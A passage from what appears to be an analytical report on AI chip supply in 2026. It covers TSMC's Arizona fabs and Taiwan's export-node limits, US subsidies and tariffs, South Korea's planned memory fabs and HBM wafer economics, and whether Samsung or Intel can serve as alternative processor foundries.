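Amkor, the American packaging company, is supposed to help fill this gap. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement to provide packaging and testing to TSMC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026; Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). Amkor then enlarged its planned Arizona campus to include 93,000 square metres of cleanroom space, almost three times the earlier plan (Evertiq, *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12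 billion investment*, 2026).

Amkor originally planned to start production in early 2028, so TSMC's 3 nm fab could be running for several months before much advanced packaging is available nearby. TSMC can keep sending the wafers to Taiwan for packaging in the meantime, so the delay matters little unless there is a disruption in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's limits on its newest processes

Taiwan's government also controls which technologies TSMC can use abroad. In 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which overseas fabs must stay two generations behind the most advanced process at home. An earlier version required a gap of only one generation.

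The rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC started 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to start A14 production there in 2028. If only full nodes count, 3 nm will not be two generations behind until A14 arrives, but TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027. That plan fits the rule more easily if A16 counts as a separate generation or if processes still in development count.

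The rule is less restrictive for AI chips than it sounds, because accelerator designers often wait for a node to mature, as Nvidia did with Rubin. But it could delay A14 production in Arizona well beyond 2028, and it keeps process development engineers in Taiwan.

### Subsidies, tariffs and the US–Taiwan agreement

In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion for factories to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. In November 2024 the government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona fabs. The grants were about a tenth of the investment planned at the time, but are only 2.5% of the $265 billion total.

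In 2025, Congress raised the 2022 act's tax credit from 25% to 35% of the cost of eligible buildings and machines. On $100 billion of eligible spending, TSMC would save $35 billion. The act limits the credit to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline. Demand for AI chips may have been reason enough to start, but the credit also gave TSMC a financial reason not to wait.

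Tariffs added another kind of pressure. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law allows the president to tax imports on national-security grounds. In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. He exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff barely raised the cost of compute in the United States. He also left open the possibility of broader chip tariffs.

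The United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement the next day. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and offered protection from future chip tariffs.

The protection depends on how much a company builds in America. While a fab is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A fab planned for 30,000 wafers a month would allow tariff-free imports equal to 75,000 wafers a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. A company importing near its limit has reason to start another fab as each one opens.

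Under the lower limit, a company would have to make 40% of the chips it supplies to the United States there to avoid the tariffs entirely. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set a goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

The two governments signed a fuller text on 12 February, but it still needed approval from Taiwan's legislature. Eight days later the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the general tariffs did not authorise them, which removed the original basis for the 15% rate. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so chip tariffs remained a threat and TSMC still had a reason to want the exemption.

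These policies probably brought some investment forward, but customers were also asking TSMC for wafers made in America. Wei attributed the January speed-up to demand from AI customers, most of them in the United States. Limited land and power in Taiwan gave TSMC another reason to build elsewhere.

### How many AI chips could do without Taiwan

In late 2026, TSMC could probably supply only a few per cent of its accelerators without relying on Taiwan. If the first Arizona fab made 20,000 wafers a month, as TSMC originally planned, and sold them at $20,000 each, it would earn about a tenth of the company's revenue from the 5 nm family, which includes 4 nm. Packaging is a tighter limit than wafer production, because outside firms were due to package only about 8% of high-end accelerators in 2025, and the largest of them, ASE, is also Taiwanese.

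The second fab will help towards the end of the decade. The SemiAnalysis model from March implies that TSMC made at least 90,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in 2026. If each of the four new 3 nm fabs adds 30,000 a month, Arizona would make about 14% of the total, and Japan another 14%. By Wei's usual timetable, Arizona would reach full output between late 2028 and late 2029, with Japan a little later.

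Turning those wafers into accelerators would require much more packaging capacity. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. Packaging 14% of that total in Arizona would take capacity for about 36,000 wafers a month, more than twice what ASE and Amkor together were expected to have at the end of 2025. If Amkor starts on time and expands quickly, perhaps a tenth of TSMC's accelerators could be made without Taiwanese fabs or packaging plants by 2029. Using Japan's wafers as well could raise the share towards a quarter, but that would require still more packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

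A larger shift would have to wait until the 2030s. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once the site is complete, but it has given no date. By Wei's timetable, even the fifth fab would not reach full output until some time between late 2029 and late 2031, and Taiwan's technology limits could delay it further. The July investment could raise the 30% figure, but 13 of the 18 or 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants that TSMC plans to build over the next few years are in Taiwan.

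## South Korea's new fabs and the shortage of memory chips

TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and Japan will make processors, but every accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of that comes from South Korean companies. Samsung and SK Hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to ABC News' *South Korean tech giants to build a $518B chipmaking hub* (2026). In 2025 each company had roughly a third of DRAM sales, and Micron, an American company, had about a quarter. SK Hynix also had more than half the HBM market.

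Both Korean companies are planning very large new fabs. Most of these will make memory, so they could ease that part of the AI chip shortage without reducing the dependence on TSMC for processors.

### How HBM uses up memory wafers

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, but a wafer of HBM yields much less memory because each die needs space for vertical connections through the silicon, and one bad die or joint can spoil a whole stack. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected HBM's wafer use per bit to rise from about three times that of ordinary DRAM to nearly four times as the industry moved to HBM4 that year, and to rise again with HBM4's successor in 2027.

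Suppose a company processes 100 memory wafers a month and gets 12 units of memory from each wafer of ordinary DRAM. If HBM takes three times as many wafers to make the same amount of memory, each HBM wafer yields four units. If it takes four times as many, each yields three.

| Wafers used for HBM | Ratio | HBM output | Ordinary output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 1,120 |
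| 25 | 3 to 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 33⅓ | 4 to 1 | 100 | 800 | 900 |

Moving 15 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM adds 60 units of HBM and removes 180 units of ordinary memory, a ratio of three to one. When the ratio rises to four to one, the company has to move another eight wafers to keep its HBM output the same, which cuts its output of ordinary memory by a further 11%.

The market in 2026 was probably close to the middle row. SemiAnalysis's demand figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers wanted that year. Making those bits would take about 23% of the world's DRAM wafers if HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, or 28% if it needs four times as much.

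Each new accelerator also carries more HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50% more than Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra should have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD is giving the MI400 50% more than the MI350, while Google and Amazon are moving from stacks of eight dies to stacks of twelve. Nvidia also wants its HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers find hard to reach with acceptable yields. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to those speeds than Micron was.

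AI systems also need a lot of ordinary memory. Each Vera processor in a Rubin system comes with 1,536 GB, three times as much as its predecessor, so a rack with 36 of them holds about 55,000 GB. Chiam and colleagues expected cloud companies to start replacing their ageing ordinary servers at the same time, which would add to demand.

Phone and PC makers could give up some memory, but probably not enough. A 10% fall in consumer shipments would free only about 3% of the DRAM supply, and SemiAnalysis thought memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10 to 15%. A 25% fall would free nearly 80% as many bits as the whole HBM market needed, but the same wafers would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, which would raise HBM supply by about a quarter.

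TSMC's C.C. Wei was more hopeful in June 2026. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that he thought PC makers might use less memory and accept lower specifications. He expected supply and demand to balance eventually because companies would not want to suffer for a third year in a row.

### Why ordinary memory became the better business

HBM normally earns more per wafer than ordinary DRAM, which is why memory makers moved wafers to it. That advantage shrank or disappeared in 2026, when memory prices rose six- or sevenfold, according to Intel's chief executive, while HBM stayed at its contract prices.

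Suppose, in the same example, that ordinary memory sells for $1 a unit and HBM for $5. At the three-to-one ratio, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in $12 and a wafer of HBM brings in $20. If the ordinary price doubles while the HBM contract price stays at $5, the ordinary wafer brings in $24 and becomes the better product. With HBM4, the ratio is four to one, so HBM has to sell for four times the ordinary price to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking and testing.

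If accelerator companies offer more for HBM in the 2027 contracts, memory makers will probably switch wafers back to it, and ordinary memory will become even scarcer. Memory makers can relieve both shortages only by processing more wafers in total.

High prices give memory makers a strong reason to add those wafers, but all three large producers see the same prices and risk expanding at the same time.

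### The money announced and the fabs under construction

On 29 June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung and the chairmen of Samsung and SK Group announced a new chipmaking hub in southwestern South Korea. The two companies said they would invest 800 trillion won ($518 billion) and build two fabs each. All four would make memory, according to *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (Yi, 2026). The announcement also included 550 trillion won for AI data centres, and the government promised more than 30 trillion won over 15 years for next-generation chips.

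The 800 trillion won comes to about $130 billion per fab, more than four times Bajarin's rough figure of $30 billion for a new one. The fabs are probably much larger than usual, and the total may include machines that the companies would buy over many years. The total equals about eight years of TSMC's capital spending at the 2026 rate.

Other published totals cover different projects. *South Korea's southwest chip hub grows from memory fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives a total of 896 trillion won for the southwest, including data centres and packaging by Amkor. Samsung also plans to spend 2,030 trillion won ($1.35 trillion) at Pyeongtaek and Yongin, its main sites near Seoul, according to *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (The Korea Times, 2026). These totals reflect long-term intentions, so board approvals and construction work are better evidence of what the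 companies will build soon.

| Site | Money | State in late 2026 | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin | 35.2 trillion won approved for second phase | first fab under construction | first fab in 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (M17) | 19.1 trillion won approved | board approval in August | no public date |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek (P5) | part of the 2,030 trillion won plan | under construction | 2028, by a 2025 plan |
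| Samsung, Yongin | part of the 2,030 trillion won plan | site preparation | first fab in 2029, all six by 2040 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, Gwangju | 800 trillion won announced | air base still on the site | June 2030 |

SK Hynix's Yongin fab is the closest to adding supply. In August the company's board approved spending 54.3 trillion won ($38 billion) on Yongin and Cheongju through 2031, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). That is about a seventh of what SK Hynix has promised for the southwest alone. The first Yongin fab will also have a test line, due to open in May 2027, where small Korean suppliers can try their materials and machines under factory conditions.

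Samsung's part of Yongin is several years behind. *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026) describes a 7.78 km² site for six fabs, which will make both memory and chips for foundry customers. Crews had cleared trees by the end of September, and the main site work was due to start in October. The public developer, Korea Land & Housing Corporation, aims to have the land ready for Samsung to start its first fab by 2028. Samsung wants to open that fab in 2029. If building starts in 2028, the company will have at most two years to finish, while Wei usually estimates that building a fab takes two to three.

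Samsung already has working fabs and a trained workforce at Pyeongtaek, where it restarted construction of a fifth fab, P5, in late 2025. New capacity there should therefore arrive before any at Samsung's Yongin site.

HBM also needs packaging plants to stack the dies. Samsung and SK hynix plan to build these in the central Chungcheong region as part of an industry-wide investment of 392 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK hynix to build HBM packaging fabs in Chungcheong region* (2026). Work there has moved faster than in the southwest. Samsung broke ground on three projects in the region on 12 November, according to 안 (2026), in *[지방시대 新성장엔진]〈3〉중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'…메가프로젝트 이행 속도 갈린다*. President Lee attended the ceremony at Samsung's Onyang campus, where the company plans to expand HBM production.

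### The plan to open fabs two years early

In November the South Korean government set out to open new fabs at least two years ahead of schedule. Wang (2026) reported in *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years* that the government would speed up construction approvals and infrastructure to support 1,600 trillion won of private investment.

Ministers had announced 13 rule changes in October. 박 (2026), in *반도체 공장 인허가·보상·설계 동시에…13개 규제 개선 추진*, described the main one, which would let officials handle permits, land compensation and design at the same time instead of one after another. Other changes would let companies store spare parts for their machines in advance and delay paying tax on imported construction equipment. Several changes need new laws, and the package gave no target for how much time they would save.

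The government has shown at Yongin that it can approve plans faster. It approved the plan for Samsung's site in one year and nine months, which LH says is two years and nine months faster than average. In July, Samsung had already brought forward the opening of its first Yongin fab by one or two years, so the November target may partly repeat an earlier promise.

Faster permits help only until something else, such as the shortage of chipmaking machines, holds up the work. A fab that opens two years early also needs its electricity and water by then.

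### An air base on the southwestern site

In July the government chose Gwangju's airport as the site for the southwestern fabs (Lee, 2026, *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub*). The South Korean air force uses the airport as a base and shares it with the United States. For more than a decade, nearby towns had refused to take the base.

In November, industry minister Kim Jung-kwan and other officials gave parliament a timetable for building two fabs (박, 2026, *김정관 "호남 반도체 클러스터 팹 배치, 이달 안에 마무리 예정"*). The government could designate the industrial site in the second half of 2027 and supply power and water to its first part by the end of 2028. The companies would finish both fabs by the end of 2029 and begin mass production in June 2030. If ramping up takes one to two years, as Wei estimates, the fabs would reach full output between mid-2031 and mid-2032.

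The air force plans to spread the base's work among other airfields by the middle of 2028, then move to a new base in Muan County at the end of 2032. 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수*, reported several doubts about this schedule. The United States must agree to return the land it uses. That land will also need a pollution survey and possibly a clean-up. An adviser on military relocation in another city said that cleaning up former American bases near Seoul took at least four or five years. Defence researchers also warned that scattered aircraft might not be able to do everything the base does now.

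A clean-up of that length starting in mid-2028 would end in 2032 or 2033, well after the planned start of production. But the American and shared areas cover about 1.7 km² of the roughly 8.3 km² site, so the companies could start elsewhere on it. The government is considering construction on parts of the site before the base leaves.

Muan's cooperation is a more hopeful sign. The county dropped its earlier conditions after the chip plan became public. On 1 December it agreed with Gwangju to help settle the new base's location quickly, according to Edaily's *전남광주시·무안군, 군 공항 이전 '맞손'…반도체 클러스터도 탄력* (2026). But five months after choosing the airport for chips, the government had still not made a final decision on where the air force would go.

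### Suppliers, power, water and regional politics

The southwest has South Korea's weakest group of suppliers of chip materials, parts and equipment, according to government data given to a member of parliament and reported in *South Korea's southwest chip hub plan faces supplier gap* (Wang, 2026). New fabs can attract suppliers, but a fab that opens before they arrive has to bring parts and technicians from farther away.

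SK Hynix is spending 1.4 trillion won over five years to help smaller suppliers, and that sum includes its share of the Yongin test line. Dina (2026) reported in *Trinity Fab* that developing and certifying a new machine usually takes about five years, and that one equipment maker expected the test line to shorten this by about a year. The line should strengthen the Korean industry as a whole, but its location will give suppliers another reason to stay near Yongin.

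Samsung and SK Hynix originally wanted to concentrate their new fabs at Yongin, partly because workers could move there more easily. Nam (2026), in *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk*, quoted industry officials who thought the government should be more flexible about the date for the southwestern cluster. A vice minister said that securing land for Samsung's Yongin site had taken seven to nine years and that the government aimed to do the same in the southwest in two to three.

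Politics is part of the reason for the hurry. The southwest has long supported Lee's Democratic Party and has less industry than the area around Seoul. The June 2030 target coincides with the end of his single term. Spreading investment around the country is a reasonable goal, but it means the site and date are weaker evidence of what the companies would have done on their own. Kim told parliament that none of the companies had shown any wish to withdraw.

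Government officials justify the site mainly by its electricity supply. They say the region's renewable power will help chipmakers whose customers want cleaner production, and that the Hanbit nuclear plant can supply the rest, with more reactors under consideration. For water, the government may take over a dam near Gwangju so that it can raise the dam's height sooner. But a person in the chip industry told 권 that the companies could not decide when or how much to invest until the power and water plans were more definite.

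Yongin has some of the same problems. Residents object to new transmission towers and to plans for the fabs' water supply. Environmental campaigners claimed that more than half of the landowners had refused LH's offers. LH disputed this, saying compensation was complete or in its final stages for 99% of the private land. But LH also said that only 43% of owners had accepted its offers and that the rest had gone to arbitration for more money, which supports the campaigners' figure. The dispute may raise the price of the land more than it delays the project, because the state can force the owners to sell.

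### Whether the new fabs will cause a glut

Memory makers have often expanded during a boom and then suffered when prices fell. In 2023 SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. Ko reported that Lee wanted to build quickly to take advantage of AI demand before it cooled, but a fab that opens in 2030 will depend on demand in the 2030s.

The government wants to double the country's memory capacity within five years, mainly at Yongin and other sites near Seoul. That requires growth of about 15% a year. If the whole industry in the earlier example doubled its capacity from 100 wafers to 200 in five years, and ordinary memory still needed 75, the wafers available for HBM would rise from 25 to 125. HBM output would grow fivefold, or 38% a year.

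If the world's AI computing power kept growing anywhere near as fast as in 2025, when it tripled, the new fabs alone would probably not create a glut. If demand for HBM and ordinary memory stopped growing, half of the 200 wafers in the example would have no buyer. The example leaves out improvements that fit more memory on each wafer, which would make a glut larger, and growth in demand for ordinary memory, which would make it smaller.

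The companies can limit the risk by building in stages. Much of the cost of a fab is in its machines, so Samsung or SK Hynix can prepare the land and put up a building, then wait for firmer orders before installing the machines. 권 found that people in the Korean industry were already treating the announcement of four southwestern fabs as separate from the decision on when to invest.

A glut would hurt memory makers but help AI companies, which would pay less for HBM. If the losses led Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to cut investment at the same time, however, the glut could lead to another shortage.

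### A state-sponsored foundry without an operator

South Korea also has a much smaller plan for chips other than memory. In December 2025 the government announced a foundry for the country's fabless companies, which design chips but own no factories. 박 (2026), in *'국가 1호 상생 파운드리' 1년째 첫걸음도 못뗐다*, put the cost at 4.5 trillion won, with private companies holding 52% and public bodies 48%. The foundry would make chips of about 40 nm on 300 mm wafers outside the Seoul region, and reserve capacity for Korean designers' prototypes and production.

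Small chip designers can struggle to get production capacity at a large foundry, especially when bigger customers are waiting. A 40 nm fab could make products such as controllers, sensors and display chips for them, but not modern accelerators, because its technology is many generations behind TSMC's 3 nm node.

A year after the announcement, the government had still not found a company to run the foundry. Samsung was concentrating on advanced processes, and SK keyfoundry mainly worked with smaller 200 mm wafers. A third candidate, DB HiTek, disagreed with the government about the location and how to divide the costs. A foundry that serves many small customers may also have trouble filling its production lines. 박 reported calls for stronger incentives so that an operator could expect a profit.

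The original plan was to complete the foundry in 2028. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, began mass production about three years after the company that runs it was created, and that project had an operator from the start. The Korean foundry still needs a feasibility study, a company and a site, so it is unlikely to open before 2030.

### More memory, but few more processors

A new memory fab cannot easily take over work from TSMC. A DRAM die repeats a simple storage cell billions of times, while a processor has more varied circuits and many more layers of wiring. The two kinds of fab share some machines but need different processes and engineering skills. Converting a memory fab to make processors would take years and reduce the supply of memory, which accelerators also need.

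Samsung's Yongin site is the main exception, since it will include foundry production. Samsung has also won some orders for AI processors. But the first Yongin fab will not open before 2029, and the site is not due to reach full size until 2040. In June, reporters asked Wei about a South Korean competitor's aim of catching up with TSMC within ten years. He called it "totally a pipe dream" and said the competitor had set the same goal 20 years earlier. Wei has an interest in dismissing a rival, but TSMC's far larger share of foundry revenue supports his view that catching up will be difficult.

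South Korea's new fabs can still increase the number of accelerators that ship if HBM is the scarcest part when they open. If processor wafers are scarcer, the extra memory will mostly go into ordinary servers, PCs and phones. The newest DRAM processes also use EUV lithography for some layers, so Samsung and SK Hynix will compete with TSMC for ASML's scarce machines.

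## Samsung and Intel as alternative makers of AI processors

South Korea's new fabs will mostly make memory, so a company that cannot get enough processor wafers from TSMC has few alternatives. Outside China, Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make advanced processors in volume, and each sells a process meant to compete with TSMC's 2 nm node. But in the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's foundry revenue was about 12 times Samsung's. Intel earned only $293 million from outside foundry customers that quarter, according to its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026).

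### What it costs to change foundry

A chip design starts as a description of its logic, which a company can take to any foundry. Engineers then turn the logic into a physical layout using a process design kit, a set of files that describes the foundry's transistors, wiring and design rules. A different foundry has different transistors and rules, so the engineers have to lay out the chip again and recheck its timing, heat and power use.

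An accelerator also contains ready-made blocks from other suppliers, such as the circuits that exchange data with HBM. The supplier has to redesign each block for the new process and test it in silicon. Suppliers do this first for TSMC, where most of their customers are. The designer can order masks only once the blocks are ready. A full set at the leading edge costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first wafers take months to arrive. A serious mistake means new masks and another wait. The whole move usually takes two to three years.

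The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a chip costs about $540 million at 5 nm and more than $700 million at 2 nm. Those totals include software and logic design, which a company would not need to pay for again when moving an existing design to another manufacturer. Moving a large accelerator would therefore cost less than designing a new one, but the bill could still reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

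A lower wafer price seldom justifies the cost of moving a chip to another foundry. If the move costs $300 million and the new foundry charges $5,000 less per wafer, the customer must buy 60,000 wafers to recover the cost. In a shortage, though, the new foundry supplies wafers that the customer could not otherwise get. If each one earns the customer $100,000, as in the earlier model of TSMC's investment, 3,000 wafers are enough, or 6,000 if the new foundry's yield is half as good. The shortage has therefore given AI companies a much better reason to switch than price did, provided it lasts until the new chip is ready.

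Poor yield can still make a product late, scarce or slow. Qualcomm had Samsung make its main phone processor in late 2021, when the press reported a yield of around 35%. About six months later, Qualcomm released a version made by TSMC that was faster and used less power. Nvidia made its 2020 gaming GPUs at Samsung, then went back to TSMC for the next generation.

A company with enough volume can use two foundries at once. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the processor for the same iPhone model. Samsung's die measured about 96 mm² and TSMC's about 105 mm², so Apple in effect paid for two physical designs of the same chip.

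### Why rivals struggle to catch up

TSMC's high volume helps it raise yields, and good yields bring in more orders. A rival needs orders to improve its yields, but customers want to see good yields before they order. Outside suppliers also wait for a rival to have customers before they adapt their circuit blocks to its process, and the lack of those blocks puts off more customers.

In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might stop developing 14A, its next manufacturing process, if it could not find a major outside customer. The warning gave potential customers a reason to wait, since they could spend years designing chips for a process that Intel might never finish.

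Intel and Samsung can make their own products before making chips for outside customers. Intel has PC and server processors, and Samsung has chips for its phones. These give them practice, but mostly on dies much smaller than those in the biggest accelerators. When capacity is short, outside customers must also compete with these products for wafers.

### Samsung's 2 nm process and the Taylor fab

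In 2022, Samsung began making 3 nm chips with a new kind of transistor called gate-all-around, which TSMC did not adopt until its 2 nm process. Samsung won few large customers despite being first, because its yields were poor. Its 2 nm process, SF2, went into volume production in late 2025 with a processor for Samsung's own phones. Korean press reports put the yield at about 30% in early 2025 and 50 to 60% near the end of the year, but Samsung did not publish a figure.

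In 2021 Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, which it planned to open in 2024. It then slowed the work, and press reports blamed a lack of customers. In December 2024 the US government awarded the company up to $4.7 billion. By then Samsung planned to invest $37 billion in Texas.

In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung, running to the end of 2033, for a chip called AI6 that Samsung will make at Taylor. Elon Musk called that sum the bare minimum. Spread evenly, it comes to about $2 billion a year, which would buy roughly 8,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. That is less than a tenth of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, but the contract gives Samsung years of steady work on one design.

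*三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026) reports that Samsung also has a contract for AI5, the chip before AI6. TSMC is due to make AI5 as well. Musk said in 2025 that the two versions would differ slightly because each foundry turns a design into physical form differently, but Tesla wanted its software to run identically on both. Most of these chips are for cars and robots, so they will do little to relieve the shortage in data centres.

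钟 reported in July 2026 that Samsung was making inference chips for Nvidia's Groq line and that the industry expected the Taylor fab to start volume production in 2027. By Wei's usual timetable, it would reach full output in 2028 or 2029.

The size of Samsung's order book is less certain. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals*, relayed an industry estimate that the backlog could approach 50 trillion won ($32.6 billion). That would equal about two and a half years of Samsung's foundry revenue, and Tesla's 2025 contract would make up half of the backlog. 钟 counted the 50 trillion won as orders already won and included Google's TPU, although the same article said Google was still considering Samsung. The total probably combines signed contracts with orders Samsung still hopes to win.

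### The reports about Anthropic

Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was considering making its own chips, and on 2 July The Information reported that the company was in talks with Samsung. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic had not decided what the chip would be for or how powerful it would be, and might still drop the project. Anthropic said that chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its plans, but had nothing to add about Samsung.

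On 14 July, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* that Samsung had reportedly secured a contract from Anthropic. Two days later, 钟 cited a Korean report that Samsung had decided to accept the work, using its 2 nm process. The chip had no agreed purpose on 2 July, so its design could hardly have been finished by the middle of the month, and any deal at that stage was probably to reserve capacity.

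*Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 7 August 2026) described an inference chip that Samsung would reportedly manufacture. On 12 October, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* described a first run of about 200,000 chips on SF2, with Broadcom handling the design. Yet it said Samsung "may be on the verge" of winning the deal, which other outlets had reported as won three months earlier. Neither Samsung nor Anthropic has confirmed an order.

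The reported chip would perform about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly twice the rated speed of an H100. A run of 200,000 would equal about 400,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The order would still be small for a foundry, since Samsung would need only about 11,000 wafers if each chip used two of the largest possible dies and 60% of the dies worked. Design & Reuse noted that custom chip projects usually run to millions of units, and said Anthropic was probably testing whether it could build the networking, racks and cooling too.

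The reports disagree about where Samsung would make the chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) gave the location as South Korea, while analysts cited by 钟 saw the Taylor plant's planned 2027 opening as an attraction. Making the chip in either place would reduce Anthropic's dependence on Taiwan.

Availability is the most convincing reason for Anthropic to choose Samsung. 钟's sources said customers had booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity into 2028 or 2029. Samsung can also sell HBM and packaging along with the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all invested in Anthropic in May 2026. Because Samsung is an investor, an order from Anthropic would be somewhat weaker evidence that Samsung has the best process.

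### Intel's losses and its new shareholders

Intel led the industry until its 10 nm process arrived years late and TSMC overtook it. In 2021 Intel set out to win foundry customers and began building fabs for them. In 2024 it lost $18.8 billion, and its foundry business had an operating loss of more than $13 billion. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, cut jobs and investment. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

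Three investors bought Intel shares in August and September 2025.

| Investor | Announced | Amount | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 18 August | $2 billion | $23.00 |
| US government | 22 August | $8.9 billion | $20.47 |
| Nvidia | 18 September | $5 billion | $23.28 |

Nvidia's investment in Intel came with a plan for Intel to design processors that work with Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia did not promise to have any GPUs made in Intel's fabs, though such orders would have been more useful to the foundry than the money.

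Intel's finances have since improved. Its revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and data-centre sales rose 78% (Blackwood, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, 2026). AI agents need many ordinary processors, and Intel could not make enough to meet demand. It also raised $23 billion by selling new shares. The recovery is fragile, however. On 30 October, after Intel forecast weaker results for the fourth quarter, its shares fell by as much as 30% (Europa Press, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares*, 2026).

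Intel's foundry still loses money, with an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter and $1.9 billion in the third (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Nearly all its revenue comes from other parts of Intel. Outside customers paid only 5% of the $5.8 billion it took in during the second quarter. Blackwood's figures imply that they paid about $400 million in the third, which is growth from a very small base.

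### Should a government own part of a foundry?

The US government paid for its stake of almost 10% with money it had already promised Intel. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry.

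One argument for the government's stake in Intel is that a second source benefits companies that never pay for it. If Intel has a good process, Nvidia and AMD can bargain harder with TSMC even if they order nothing from Intel, so each would like someone else to cover Intel's losses. This weakens Thompson's proposal that customers should fund a rival, but a government can avoid the problem by paying on everyone's behalf. The United States also has a military interest in a domestic company that develops its own leading-edge processes, since TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan and Samsung does most of its in South Korea.

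Taxpayers also got Intel shares in return for the grants. Intel closed at $38.16 on the day of its October 2025 results, according to AZ Tech Council. At that price, the shares the government was receiving for $8.9 billion were worth about $16.5 billion.

Much of that gain came at the expense of other shareholders. Intel holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow and releases them as the government pays. The payments are fixed, so when the share price rises, Intel owes more valuable shares for the same cash. Intel (2026) recorded a $13.6 billion loss on these shares in the first half of the year, over four times the $3.2 billion it was to receive. This accounting charge is the main reason Intel had an $11 billion net loss in the second quarter despite making an operating profit.

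A more serious objection is that the government's stake in Intel added no money to what Washington had already promised, while the deal removed most of the conditions on the CHIPS grants. Grants tied to construction milestones pay a company for building fabs, but now that the government has shares instead, Intel can keep the money and build less.

The government also sets tariffs and export rules and buys chips for the military, so it could use those powers to help a company it partly owns. TSMC and Samsung, which are building fabs in America at Washington's urging, would then have good reason to complain. A chip designer might order from Intel to please the government, and such an order would not show that Intel's process was good. Some foreign buyers may trust Intel less, and the company lists the government's stake among the risks to its business. Politicians might also keep a failing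 foundry open because closing it would be embarrassing.

There is little sign so far that the stake has brought Intel customers. Intel announced its first outside customer for volume work on 18A, its newest process, only 15 months after the stake. By then TSMC had no spare capacity and Intel's process had improved, and these explain the order better than the stake does. The stake may have reassured other investors, but a government promise to buy wafers would have dealt more directly with the foundry's lack of orders.

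Customers may now provide some of that commitment. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that some were considering buying shares or paying in advance to secure capacity. Intel said it did not need to raise money. Prepayments would still be valuable, because a customer that has paid for wafers is much more likely to finish the chip.

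### The 18A and 14A processes

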